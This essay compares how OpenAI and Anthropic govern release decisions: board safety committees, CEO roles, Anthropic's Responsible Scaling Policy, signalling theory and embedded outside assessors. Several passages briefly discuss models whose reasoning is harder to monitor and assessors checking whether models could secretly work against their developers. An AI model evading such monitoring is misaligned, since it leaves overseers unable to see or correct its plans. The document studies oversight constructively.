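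In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three, though he called these numbers subjective. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but that he was encouraged by how seriously the SSC's other members took it.

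The *OpenAI Report Card* dismisses the appointment as the minimum the memorandum required and suggests that OpenAI wanted good publicity after the Hugging Face incident. The timing supports that suspicion, but OpenAI could have met the requirement by appointing a much less outspoken director. The Foundation said its governance was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions".

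His effect on votes depends on the committee's other members, and the announcement named only him and Kolter. If the others are still D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, two of the five members serve only the Foundation, which is 40% of the committee compared with 18% of the full board. Under Delaware's default voting rules, with all five present, those two would need a third vote to halt a release, or to block one if releases need the committee's approval.

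Christiano also wrote that people should judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. The SSC publishes so little that it is hard to judge by that standard.

### A letter from three dismissed researchers

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. About a week later, they wrote to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise safety concerns or work with outsiders.

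Korbak and colleagues also denied leaking information to the press about new model designs that would be harder to monitor, and said their contacts with outsiders had been part of their jobs and within the company's norms at the time. Wang, who had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting, said she had opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. This is only the researchers' side, and it doesn't settle whether they broke OpenAI's policies.

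The dismissals matter to the SSC whether or not the three broke any rules. Korbak was the technical contact for METR in the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni also worked on it. Executives therefore dismissed two people involved in an inquiry that the committee was supposed to oversee. If the board had to approve the dismissal of people who inform it, as Fama and Jensen suggest for senior managers, the directors would have had a say. It is unclear whether the SSC was consulted.

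Balesni also said that he had discussed his work with directors and senior executives, so safety staff did have some contact with the board, as OpenAI had promised in 2024. If employees now think such contact could get them fired, the committee may hear less from them, even though its formal powers are unchanged.

In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside safety assessors in the company and to set clear rules for working with them. They had feared that OpenAI would end its relationship with METR, but in November it named METR among its first four embedded assessors. The letter may not have influenced that decision, since OpenAI had already committed to such a programme.

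Korbak and colleagues also urged OpenAI not to develop models whose reasoning would be harder to monitor. This is a good test for the SSC because the choice arises long before a release. A design that makes models cheaper or more capable could also make dangerous plans harder to spot. If the committee considered the design only at launch, OpenAI would already have spent heavily on it, and the directors would face much more pressure to accept it.

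### The documents OpenAI hasn't published

Much of the uncertainty about the SSC comes from three documents that OpenAI has kept private:

- The board resolution of September 2024 defines the committee's authority.
- The contract between the Foundation and the business sets out its approval right.
- The services agreement covers the staff and resources that the business must provide.

The memorandum requires OpenAI to give the approval contract to California's attorney general. He can therefore check whether "safety and security" covers training, internal use or a military contract, but the public can't. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to publish the contract's wording and the board resolution, and to disclose when the SSC had required safeguards or delayed a model.

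OpenAI has good reasons to keep some of the committee's work secret. Minutes might reveal security flaws or information useful to competitors, and directors may speak more openly if their words will stay private. Those reasons don't apply to a list of the committee's members or the number of releases it has reviewed. OpenAI could also report old delays without naming the models.

The business must publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission. By early September 2026, a little over ten months after the restructuring, it had not published the first one. The memorandum doesn't require these reports to cover the SSC, so OpenAI could meet its obligation without disclosing any of the committee's decisions.

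## Where does the chief executive sit in safety decisions at other AI developers?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, does not sit on its board's safety committee. But he and one colleague decide whether the company's risk assessments are good enough, and the board usually learns of their decision afterwards. Anthropic is closely comparable to OpenAI because both build some of the world's most capable AI models, and both have a body, set up to protect the company's mission, that chooses most or all of the directors.

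### Two people make the decision

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. The policy commits Anthropic to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers the models available to the public and some that only employees use, and explains whether Anthropic thinks their benefits justify their risks.

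Anthropic's experts assess the risks and write a draft report. Other employees look for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The report then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two make the "ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and about any resulting plans to develop or release models.

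They then send their decision and the report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who elect most of Anthropic's directors. In most cases, neither body has to approve the decision. The board can overrule it because executives work under the board's authority, but the directors would have to take the initiative. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, did not recall seeing an "explicit mandate" in Anthropic's share prospectus for executives to defer to the board on releases. OpenAI's chief executive also decides on releases, or designates someone to do so, but the company's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has a written power to halt them.

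Anthropic does better than OpenAI at passing on disagreement. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer have to give the directors the internal feedback along with the report, so the board should see criticisms that the two of them rejected. OpenAI's framework doesn't require anyone to tell the SSC when the company's safety advisers disagree.

Anthropic doesn't write a Risk Report for each new model, so if it publishes one on 1 January and releases a model on 1 February, the next report may not appear until July. If that model is significantly more capable than those already analysed, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis of its risks, but the policy doesn't say that this analysis has to go to the board. Directors can read the published version, and executives may well brief them anyway.

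### The second signature

Amodei can't approve a Risk Report alone, because the Responsible Scaling Officer has to approve it too. How much this restrains him depends on who holds that post. The officer is an employee and so presumably answers to Amodei, and the policy doesn't specify who appoints or dismisses the officer.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish held the post until Jared Kaplan, another co-founder, took over in 2024. A co-founder can probably argue with the chief executive more freely than a hired manager can. But Kaplan was also the company's chief science officer, and a chief scientist would struggle to meet the European Commission's rule that whoever monitors a risk must not also produce it.

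Anthropic's co-founders also have a lot of money at stake. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That is roughly 1.4% of the company. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported before Anthropic went public, each stake would be worth about $21 billion. A delay that lowered Anthropic's value by 1% would cost each co-founder about $210 million on paper. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which weakens the personal motive to avoid delays, though a founder might also want more money to give away.

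Other employees can check the work of the two people who sign. At least 200 employees receive the Risk Report without redactions, and a much larger group receives a version with very few. An engineer who ran a test can therefore notice if the report misstates the result. Until July 2026, the policy promised the unredacted report to all staff with ordinary security clearance. Anthropic narrowed access because some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely as the company grew.

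Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and the board gets quarterly updates on these reports, including those Anthropic finds baseless. When a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a director. The policy has no similar rule for reports about the chief executive. Amodei is a director, so under the wording, a report about the officer, his closest partner in these decisions, could go to him. A separate policy on reporting breaches may close this gap.

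Anthropic treats a chief executive as a possible source of danger. It recommends that once AI can automate most AI research, every leading developer should have controls that stop insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", from using powerful internal models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic doesn't promise to follow this industry-wide recommendation on its own, but its own plan for that stage includes logging all critical development work and using AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by insiders. If the search flagged the chief executive, someone else would need to see the result, and a board safety committee would be an obvious choice.

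### When the board and the Trust must approve

Anthropic requires approval from both the board and the Trust in one situation, when "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. In this kind of analysis, the company argues that its model adds little danger because other companies' models already create much of it.

Suppose Tern, the invented AI company, adopted this rule. Its new model gives usable help with breaking into computer networks in 4 of 50 attempts. If a competitor's public model already did so in 5 of 50, Tern's chief executive could argue that attackers would gain little from hers, but she would then need the board's approval. If she argued instead that her filter would block nearly all such requests, she and her Responsible Scaling Officer could approve the launch themselves.

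It makes sense to scrutinize the first argument more, since any company could use it to excuse almost any release while its competitors did the same. But the rule also gives a chief executive who wants to avoid the board a reason to be optimistic about the filter. Tern's directors would have at least as much reason to examine her claim about the filter, because it depends on tests her own staff ran.

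The policy doesn't specify who judges whether an argument about marginal risk plays a major role. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer see the report first, so the judgement probably falls to them. By contrast, Anthropic treats a report as "significantly redacted" if any one of the chief executive, the officer, the board or the Trust thinks it is. If the same rule applied to marginal risk, the directors or the trustees could insist on a vote.

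Amodei could also vote on his own report. The policy calls for approval by the board, on which he sits, and doesn't require him to abstain. The Trust's separate approval is the stronger safeguard, because no executive takes part in it.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, AI policy researchers at GovAI, proposed a simpler trigger in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, under which the board would approve every release above a certain level of capability. They expected this to add little burden and to make the company noticeably more accountable. Executives would also find this trigger harder to avoid, since a model's test scores are less open to interpretation than the role of one argument in a long report.

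### More room for judgement

Amodei has had more discretion since February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the policy. Earlier versions set capability levels and listed the protections a model would need at each level. Anthropic implied that it would pause development if it couldn't put those protections in place. The current version drops that commitment, although the company says it may still choose to pause.

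Anthropic's reason for the change is that if one company paused, the least careful developers could set the pace. Williams and Freund at first disliked the change but came to see it more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the old policy already contained an exception for when competitors lacked similar protections. The old rule also gave the company an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, because admitting it could trigger expensive protections or a halt.

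A fixed rule, however, is easier for a board to enforce. Under the old policy, a director could ask whether the required protections were in place and expect a yes or a no. Now the question is whether a model's benefits justify its risks. The chief executive has already answered that question, and directors need much more expertise to challenge his answer.

Anthropic still promises that if it has a model that could automate AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. This again depends on a judgement about competitors, and the policy doesn't specify who makes it.

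The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer also propose changes to the policy, which the board must approve after consulting the Trust. The directors can reject a change that would weaken the policy, but the trustees can only object unless they are willing to replace directors over it.

### What the Trust gained in April 2026

According to Anthropic (2026), version 3.2 of the policy, which took effect on 29 April 2026, allowed the Trust to request an outside review of a Risk Report, made the choice of reviewers subject to the Trust's approval, and required Anthropic to brief the Trust regularly.

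The outside review is the most valuable of these, because it gives the trustees information that doesn't depend on the chief executive. The reviewers see nearly everything in the report and can publish their criticisms without revealing confidential details. Neither their organisation nor the individuals doing the work may have a financial interest in Anthropic. Unless the Trust requests one, a review is compulsory only if the report covers a model that could automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. Williams and Freund had complained about these narrow conditions before version 3.2, and the Trust can now request a review even when they aren't met.

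The reviewers' comments may still come too late to affect a release. Anthropic sends them the report within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. Their criticism could arrive 37 days after the directors received the report, and even longer after Amodei approved it. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing outside reviews before the board and the Trust consider a report, and that it may eventually require this.

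The trustees need this help because few of them have a background in AI. In October 2026, four of the five places were filled. Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chaired the Trust. The others were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) thought the Trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

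The Trust has no direct power to stop an ordinary release. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus denies the Trust authority over day-to-day management and strategy. Trustees who thought a model was too dangerous could advise against releasing it and ask for a review. If that failed, they could replace the directors they had elected with people willing to overrule Amodei. That threat is powerful, but it would be hard to carry out in the few days before a launch.

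### A safety committee without the chief executive

Anthropic's board has a two-member safety and risk committee, KSL reported in October 2026. The members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, neither of whom works for Anthropic. Narasimhan has experience in an industry where companies must show that a product is safe before selling it, but neither man is an AI specialist, unlike Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano on OpenAI's committee.

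Under Delaware's default voting rules, a committee of two can act only if both members attend and agree. The Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't mention the committee. Under the policy, reports go to the full board, where Amodei has a vote.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, names Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, as both the company's president and the chair of its board. Anthropic therefore doesn't have CEO duality, but the arrangement shares some of its drawbacks, because the chair is both a senior executive and a close relative of the chief executive, whom the directors supervise. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, serves as lead independent director, which gives the other directors someone other than the chair to approach.

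Daniela Amodei also sits on the committee that nominates directors. Nasdaq usually requires independent directors to handle nominations, but Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" because the Trust elects a majority of its board. The Trust's power, which is meant to keep the board independent, therefore also lets an executive help choose candidates. The trustees have the final word on most seats, which limits the risk of a board friendly to management.

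A single vacancy can also shift the balance towards the chief executive. Before the share sale, the Trust elected four of the seven directors, and the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the LessWrong writer loops (2026). One of the Trust's seats had been empty since May, which left three directors it had elected (Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan) and three others (the two Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected). If the two groups had disagreed, Dario Amodei would have broken the tie. Anthropic planned new classes of shares for the sale, so the rule on ties may have changed. The trustees can avoid the problem by filling their seats promptly.

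Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the company's mission of developing AI responsibly. A director who opposed a safety delay could openly cite the lost revenue. OpenAI's directors are allowed to consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide on safety and security.

### Founders who control the votes

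Shareholders elect the directors whom the Trust doesn't choose, and Anthropic's founders have most of those votes. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, no matter how many ordinary shares the public buys. The share gives no right to profits, and it disappears if fewer than three founders remain in that company for 90 days.

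Dario Amodei can't vote this share alone. A majority of the founders has to agree on how to vote it, and if they can't, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The share also doesn't apply to the seats the Trust fills. Four directors chosen by the Trust could therefore dismiss Amodei even if every founder objected.

Lichtenberg compares Anthropic's share structure with those associated with Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, and Elon Musk. A chief executive who personally controlled the election of every director would have far more power over safety oversight than a committee seat would give. If Tern's chief executive held 50.1% of the votes, she could leave the safety committee and still replace any member who held up a launch, and the directors would know this when they voted.

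Special voting shares have become common. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. Since 1980, technology companies with such shares have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. Investors may have benefited from founders who could ignore short-term pressure, or the most promising companies may have been able to demand better terms for their founders. These figures measure shareholders' returns and are little help in judging how safely the companies operated.

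The Trust is supposed to prevent this sort of control at Anthropic, so its independence matters. Trustees serve one-year terms, elect their successors, and have no financial stake in the company. But the founders helped select the first trustees. Frazier called the structure "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Amodei would find that difficult to arrange over a single release, but it limits the trustees' power over him.

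Measuring directors' loyalty by when they joined also has limits at Anthropic. Amodei has led the company since its founding, so nearly every director joined after he took office and counts as co-opted, including those the Trust chose. When a founder still runs the company, it is more useful to know who picked each director and who can remove them.

### What AI laws ask of boards

AI laws and codes deal more with assessing and disclosing risks than with who sits on a safety committee. The European Commission's code comes closest to addressing whether the chief executive may sit on one, but it doesn't expressly bar executives from the board committee that oversees risk. Anthropic's safety and risk committee fits the code's division between managing and overseeing risk better than OpenAI's original committee did. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer fits less well, because the company's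 policy makes the same person responsible for approving releases, overseeing compliance and receiving complaints.

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic's endorsement of the bill listed its other main requirements. Companies must publish summaries of their risk assessments before releasing powerful new models and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and they face fines if they break the commitments in their frameworks. None of the listed requirements concerns who sits on a board or its committees.

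The law does, however, help with the reporting line by protecting employees who disclose violations, or specific and substantial dangers to the public from catastrophic risk. An Anthropic engineer who believed that Amodei had approved a misleading report would have legal protection as well as the company's own promise not to retaliate. If employees trust these protections, they could do more to inform directors than a rule about committee seats.

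Anthropic meets California's requirement with a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic says this framework covers some dangers that its Responsible Scaling Policy leaves out, including cyberattacks and nuclear weapons. The state can fine Anthropic for breaking a promise in the compliance framework. But the company describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, so the rule that the board and the Trust must approve some Risk Reports may bind it only as long as it keeps the policy. OpenAI has a similar split between its older safety framework and the one it wrote for regulators.

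Williams and Freund note that 11 other companies adopted frameworks like Anthropic's after 2023, and that these served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. If the leading developers routinely required board approval for their most dangerous models, later laws might well require it too.

### OpenAI and Anthropic compared

OpenAI's safety committee has the clearer power to stop a release. The trustees who choose Anthropic's directors are more independent of the company, because they have no financial stake in it and the Trust's special share earns nothing. By contrast, the OpenAI Foundation owns a large part of OpenAI's business, and most of the Foundation's directors also sit on that business's board.

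| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk? | Employees, then the Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts, with comments from other staff |
| Who decides on a release? | The chief executive or someone he designates | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Must directors approve first? | The SSC has an approval right; the contract that defines it is not disclosed | Only if an argument about marginal risk plays a major role; the Trust must then approve too |
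| Who can overrule the decision? | The SSC and the board | The board, under its general authority |
| Is the chief executive on the board safety committee? | Not since September 2024 | No |
| Is the chief executive on the full board? | Yes, on the boards of both the Foundation and the business | Yes |
| Who chairs the full board? | Bret Taylor, who is not an employee | Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the chief executive's sister |
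| Who chooses the directors? | The Foundation appoints those of the business | The Trust elects four of seven; the founders hold most of the votes for the rest |

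## What does the membership list tell an outsider?

OpenAI and Anthropic both keep their chief executives off the board safety committee, but they differ in who can stop a release and who chooses the directors. These differences don't appear in the membership lists. Outsiders can still learn something from a membership list, and signalling theory, a branch of economics, helps to work out how much.

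### Cheap and costly signals

A company's public act reveals a hidden quality only if companies without that quality would be less likely to do it. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) illustrates this with a model in which employers can't see how productive applicants are. Some workers are worth a wage of 1 and others a wage of 2. Education doesn't make workers more productive, but each unit costs the less productive ones 1 and the more productive ones only 0.5, perhaps because they find studying easier.

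Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. The more productive workers spend 0.75 to earn an extra 1, so they study. The others would have to spend 1.5 to earn the same extra 1, so they don't. Employers can then identify the productive workers by their education, even though it taught those workers nothing useful. If employers asked for only 0.5 units, everyone would study and employers couldn't tell who was more productive.

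Removing a chief executive from a safety committee is an easy signal to send. The board can do it with one resolution, and the chief executive keeps a seat on the full board, authority over the staff and often a say in choosing directors. In Spence's model, a signal works because it is harder to send for those who lack the quality, but this one may be easiest to send at the companies with the weakest oversight. A chief executive gives up nothing by leaving a committee that approves every launch, but loses a useful vote by leaving one that might block a launch.

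Publishing the launches that a committee refused does a company much more harm. Customers learn that a product had a dangerous flaw, and competitors learn that its launch will be late. A company with a compliant committee also has few refusals to publish, and inventing some could expose it to a fraud case. But the harm also deters companies with good committees from publishing refusals, so an outsider can't assume that a company that publishes none has had none.

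### Policies that companies announced but didn't carry out

Researchers use the term "decoupling" for adopting a policy and then carrying on as before. *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans* (Westphal and Zajac, 1994) examines it using two decades of data on 570 of the largest American companies. Many had announced plans to tie the chief executive's pay to long-term results, but a substantial number then made little or no use of them. This was more common in companies where the chief executive had more influence over the board and in companies that had performed badly. Late adopters were also more likely to adopt a plan for show, presumably because not having one had begun to look odd.

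Investors often couldn't tell whether a company would use the long-term incentive plan it had adopted for its chief executive. In *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (1998), Westphal and Zajac found that the stock market reacted favourably to these plans even at companies that didn't go on to use them.

Their *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (2001) looked at companies that announced share buybacks. Companies with powerful chief executives were again less likely to follow through, and so were those with ties to other companies that had announced buybacks without carrying them out.

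However, most announced buybacks do happen. *Actual Share Reacquisitions in Open-Market Repurchase Programs* (Stephens and Weisbach, 1998) examined 450 programmes from the 1980s. Within three years, companies bought on average 74% to 82% of the shares they had announced, but about a tenth of them bought less than 5%. Some of these may have had a good reason, such as a rise in the share price. An announcement was therefore decent evidence of how much companies would buy on average, but poor evidence of what a particular company would do.

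*Is Environmental Governance Substantive or Symbolic?* (Rodrigue, Magnan and Cho, 2013) is more relevant to safety than research on pay plans and buybacks. Rodrigue and colleagues studied companies in polluting industries and found that arrangements such as environmental committees had little effect on environmental performance. They concluded that these arrangements mostly served to manage outsiders' impressions. That may be too harsh on some of the companies, since a committee can try hard and still achieve little.

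Committees with the same formal membership can also behave very differently. For *The Audit Committee Oversight Process* (2009), Beasley, Carcello and colleagues interviewed 42 members of audit committees at listed American companies, where the law required every member to be independent. They found a mixture of real monitoring and ceremony. A membership list couldn't have distinguished the two, because all the committees would have met the same independence requirement.

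### How much should exclusion change an outsider's mind?

Imagine 1,000 AI companies, each with a board safety committee. All the figures in this example are invented. Half of the committees are strict, meaning that they would block a dangerous launch that management wants, and the other half are pliant and would let it through. Before learning anything else, an outsider should think there is a 50% chance that a given committee is strict.

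Suppose there are 500 strict committees and 500 pliant ones, and that 90% of the strict committees and 60% of the pliant ones exclude the chief executive. Then the committees without the chief executive comprise 450 strict ones and 300 pliant ones, so 60% of them are strict. The committees with the chief executive comprise 50 strict ones and 200 pliant ones, so only 20% of them are strict.

Now suppose that half of the strict committees and 5% of the pliant ones have a documented refusal, and that these rates are the same whether or not the chief executive is a member. Among the committees that exclude the chief executive, 225 strict ones and 15 pliant ones then have a documented refusal.

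| What the outsider knows | Strict | Pliant | Chance that the committee is strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Chief executive is a member | 50 | 200 | 20% |
| Chief executive is not a member | 450 | 300 | 60% |
| Not a member, and a documented refusal | 225 | 15 | 94% |
| Not a member, and no documented refusal | 225 | 285 | 44% |

Learning that the chief executive is not on the committee raises the estimate by ten percentage points, and a documented refusal raises it by another 34. Without a documented refusal, the estimate falls to 44%, which is lower than before the outsider knew anything about the committee. Finding the chief executive on the committee changes the estimate more, by 30 points, because most companies in the example exclude the chief executive.

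The same calculation is quicker with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (how often strict committees show the evidence ÷ how often pliant ones do)

A 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1. Exclusion multiplies the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, and a refusal multiplies them by 0.5 ÷ 0.05 = 10. The result is 15 to 1, or 15 chances in 16, which is about 94%. The results change a good deal with different assumptions:

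| Assumption | Chief executive is a member | Not a member | Not a member, with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 20% | 60% | 94% |
| Only 20% of pliant committees exclude the chief executive | 11% | 82% | 98% |
| 85% of pliant committees exclude the chief executive | 40% | 51% | 91% |
| 25% of pliant committees have a documented refusal | 20% | 60% | 75% |
| Only 20% of all committees are strict | 6% | 27% | 79% |

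If investors and journalists start to reward companies for excluding the chief executive, more companies with pliant committees will do it. Once 85% of those companies do, an outsider can learn almost nothing from exclusion. A legal requirement would also make exclusion uninformative, although it could still be worth having if it made committees better.

A refusal is much weaker evidence if pliant committees can easily produce one. Management could let a committee delay a minor product that wasn't ready anyway and then publicise the delay. This makes it hard to know how much weight to give Zico Kolter's testimony that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) twice formally requested delays. Sworn court testimony is more credible than a press release, but an outsider who doesn't know whether management wanted to go ahead should probably use something closer to the 25% assumption than the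 original 5%.

The calculation also assumes that every committee had the same chance to issue a documented refusal. If a cautious chief executive never proposes a dangerous launch, even the strictest committee will have nothing to refuse. Outsiders would therefore learn more if a company also published how many launches its committee had reviewed and how often management had withdrawn one before the committee decided.

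### What safety ratings measure

Few outsiders will do these calculations themselves, and some rely on published ratings. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is one of the best known. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, had seven experts grade nine AI companies on 37 indicators in six domains.

Board oversight could affect the grades through two indicators, both broader than a count of independent directors. "Company Structure & Mandate" measures whether a company has enforceable commitments to put safety before profit. "Risk Governance" covers who is responsible for risks, whether oversight is independent, how much the company discloses and whether its culture favours safety.

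Besides membership, the experts addressed who has the power to block a release. They told OpenAI to end its leaders' ability to override the Safety Advisory Group, the employees who recommend whether to release a model. They found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of executives.

Outsiders can learn much less about boards from the grades themselves. In the governance domain, Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C-, while xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai failed. Three of the domain's four indicators are about whistleblowing, and each expert could weigh the four as they liked. Anthropic's lead may therefore have more to do with how it treats employees who raise concerns than with its board.

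Governance also has a small effect on a company's overall grade, which is the average of its grades in the six domains. If OpenAI had improved from a C to a B in governance, its overall score would have risen from 2.28 to about 2.45 on a scale that runs to 4.3.

The bigger limitation is that the experts worked mainly from public documents and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify individual companies' claims and has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice. So a company that describes its committee well may score better than one that has a stricter committee but publishes less about it. The evidence also covers only the period up to 3 June 2026, before the public knew about the Hugging Face incident and before Paul Christiano joined the SSC.

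The critical *OpenAI Report Card* relies more heavily on membership. On nonprofit control and board governance, it concludes that OpenAI "met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent", largely because the two boards overlap. This measure has the advantage that anyone can check it, but a company could improve its result by appointing more directors to only one board, whether or not those directors ever opposed management.

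Ratings of ordinary companies give another reason for caution. In *Rating the Ratings* (2010), Daines, Gow and Larcker tested whether commercial scores for corporate governance predicted later problems such as lawsuits and corrected accounts. The scores predicted these problems far too weakly to justify what most of the rating firms claimed.

### METR inside Anthropic

Outside assessors who work inside a company can find out things that raters who rely on public documents can't. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has six employees in Anthropic's offices, using company equipment. They have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable for its decisions but couldn't publish everything relevant, because some of it would help malicious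 people or competitors.

METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in categories set in advance, but it has the final say on whether a passage belongs in one of those categories.

METR has already disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. This resembles a documented refusal, since an assessor that only wanted to please Anthropic would be less likely to publish it. The disagreement was mild, though, because METR agreed with the main conclusion.

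Deeper access hasn't given the public more evidence to examine. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in less depth than the October assessment, but METR could say that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had held back nothing important to its conclusions. Anthropic heavily redacted the October assessment, so readers have to take more of it on trust, even though it drew on more information.

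Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that assessors should publish as much of their evidence as they can, not only a verdict. She worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. She points out that outsiders can't judge the quality of an investigation if they see only its conclusion, which makes it easier for a company to choose a friendly assessor. Outsiders would then know who is watching the company but not how closely, as when they know only the name of an independent director.

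Critics already doubt that METR is independent enough. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and adds that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR.

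METR is funded by donations, has a conflict-of-interest policy and discloses conflicts it can't resolve. But AI companies have given it access to their models and free use of them, which it needs for its work. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares METR's role to that of bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee, but those examiners work for the government, and a bank can't remove them. Anthropic set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their independence.

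### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's arrangements differ by assessor. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within that run. Apollo Research is checking whether models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers. That could make the models safer, but an outsider will learn less from it.

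Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce staff will have six weeks of access to selected internal tests and a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI employees can otherwise use. Transluce says this is "not comparable" to employee-level access. It can request more access, which OpenAI may refuse, but it will publish its requests and any refusals. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI must approve the staff it sends.

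| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to the company's own risk assessment teams | Set areas of training, testing and internal use | A handful of models and selected tests |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them in set categories | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request them for non-public information |
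| Other limits on publication | METR can disclose that Anthropic made redactions | Employees' statements need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | Nothing about models that only employees can use |

The rule on employees' statements could matter a lot. If an engineer tells Apollo Research that managers ignored a warning, Apollo can't publish the claim unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo proves it another way. But Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, so readers at least know where to be suspicious.

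Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

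Transluce has a better route to the directors. It takes disagreements first to its contact at OpenAI, and can then raise them with executives and the SSC. If that isn't enough, it can go to the committee directly. The SSC will also get Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, including what Transluce can't publish about internal models, so the directors won't have to rely on Sam Altman's staff to summarise the results.

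Altman's absence from the SSC makes this route more useful. If he were a member, an assessor appealing a decision by OpenAI's executives would be appealing partly to the executives' boss.

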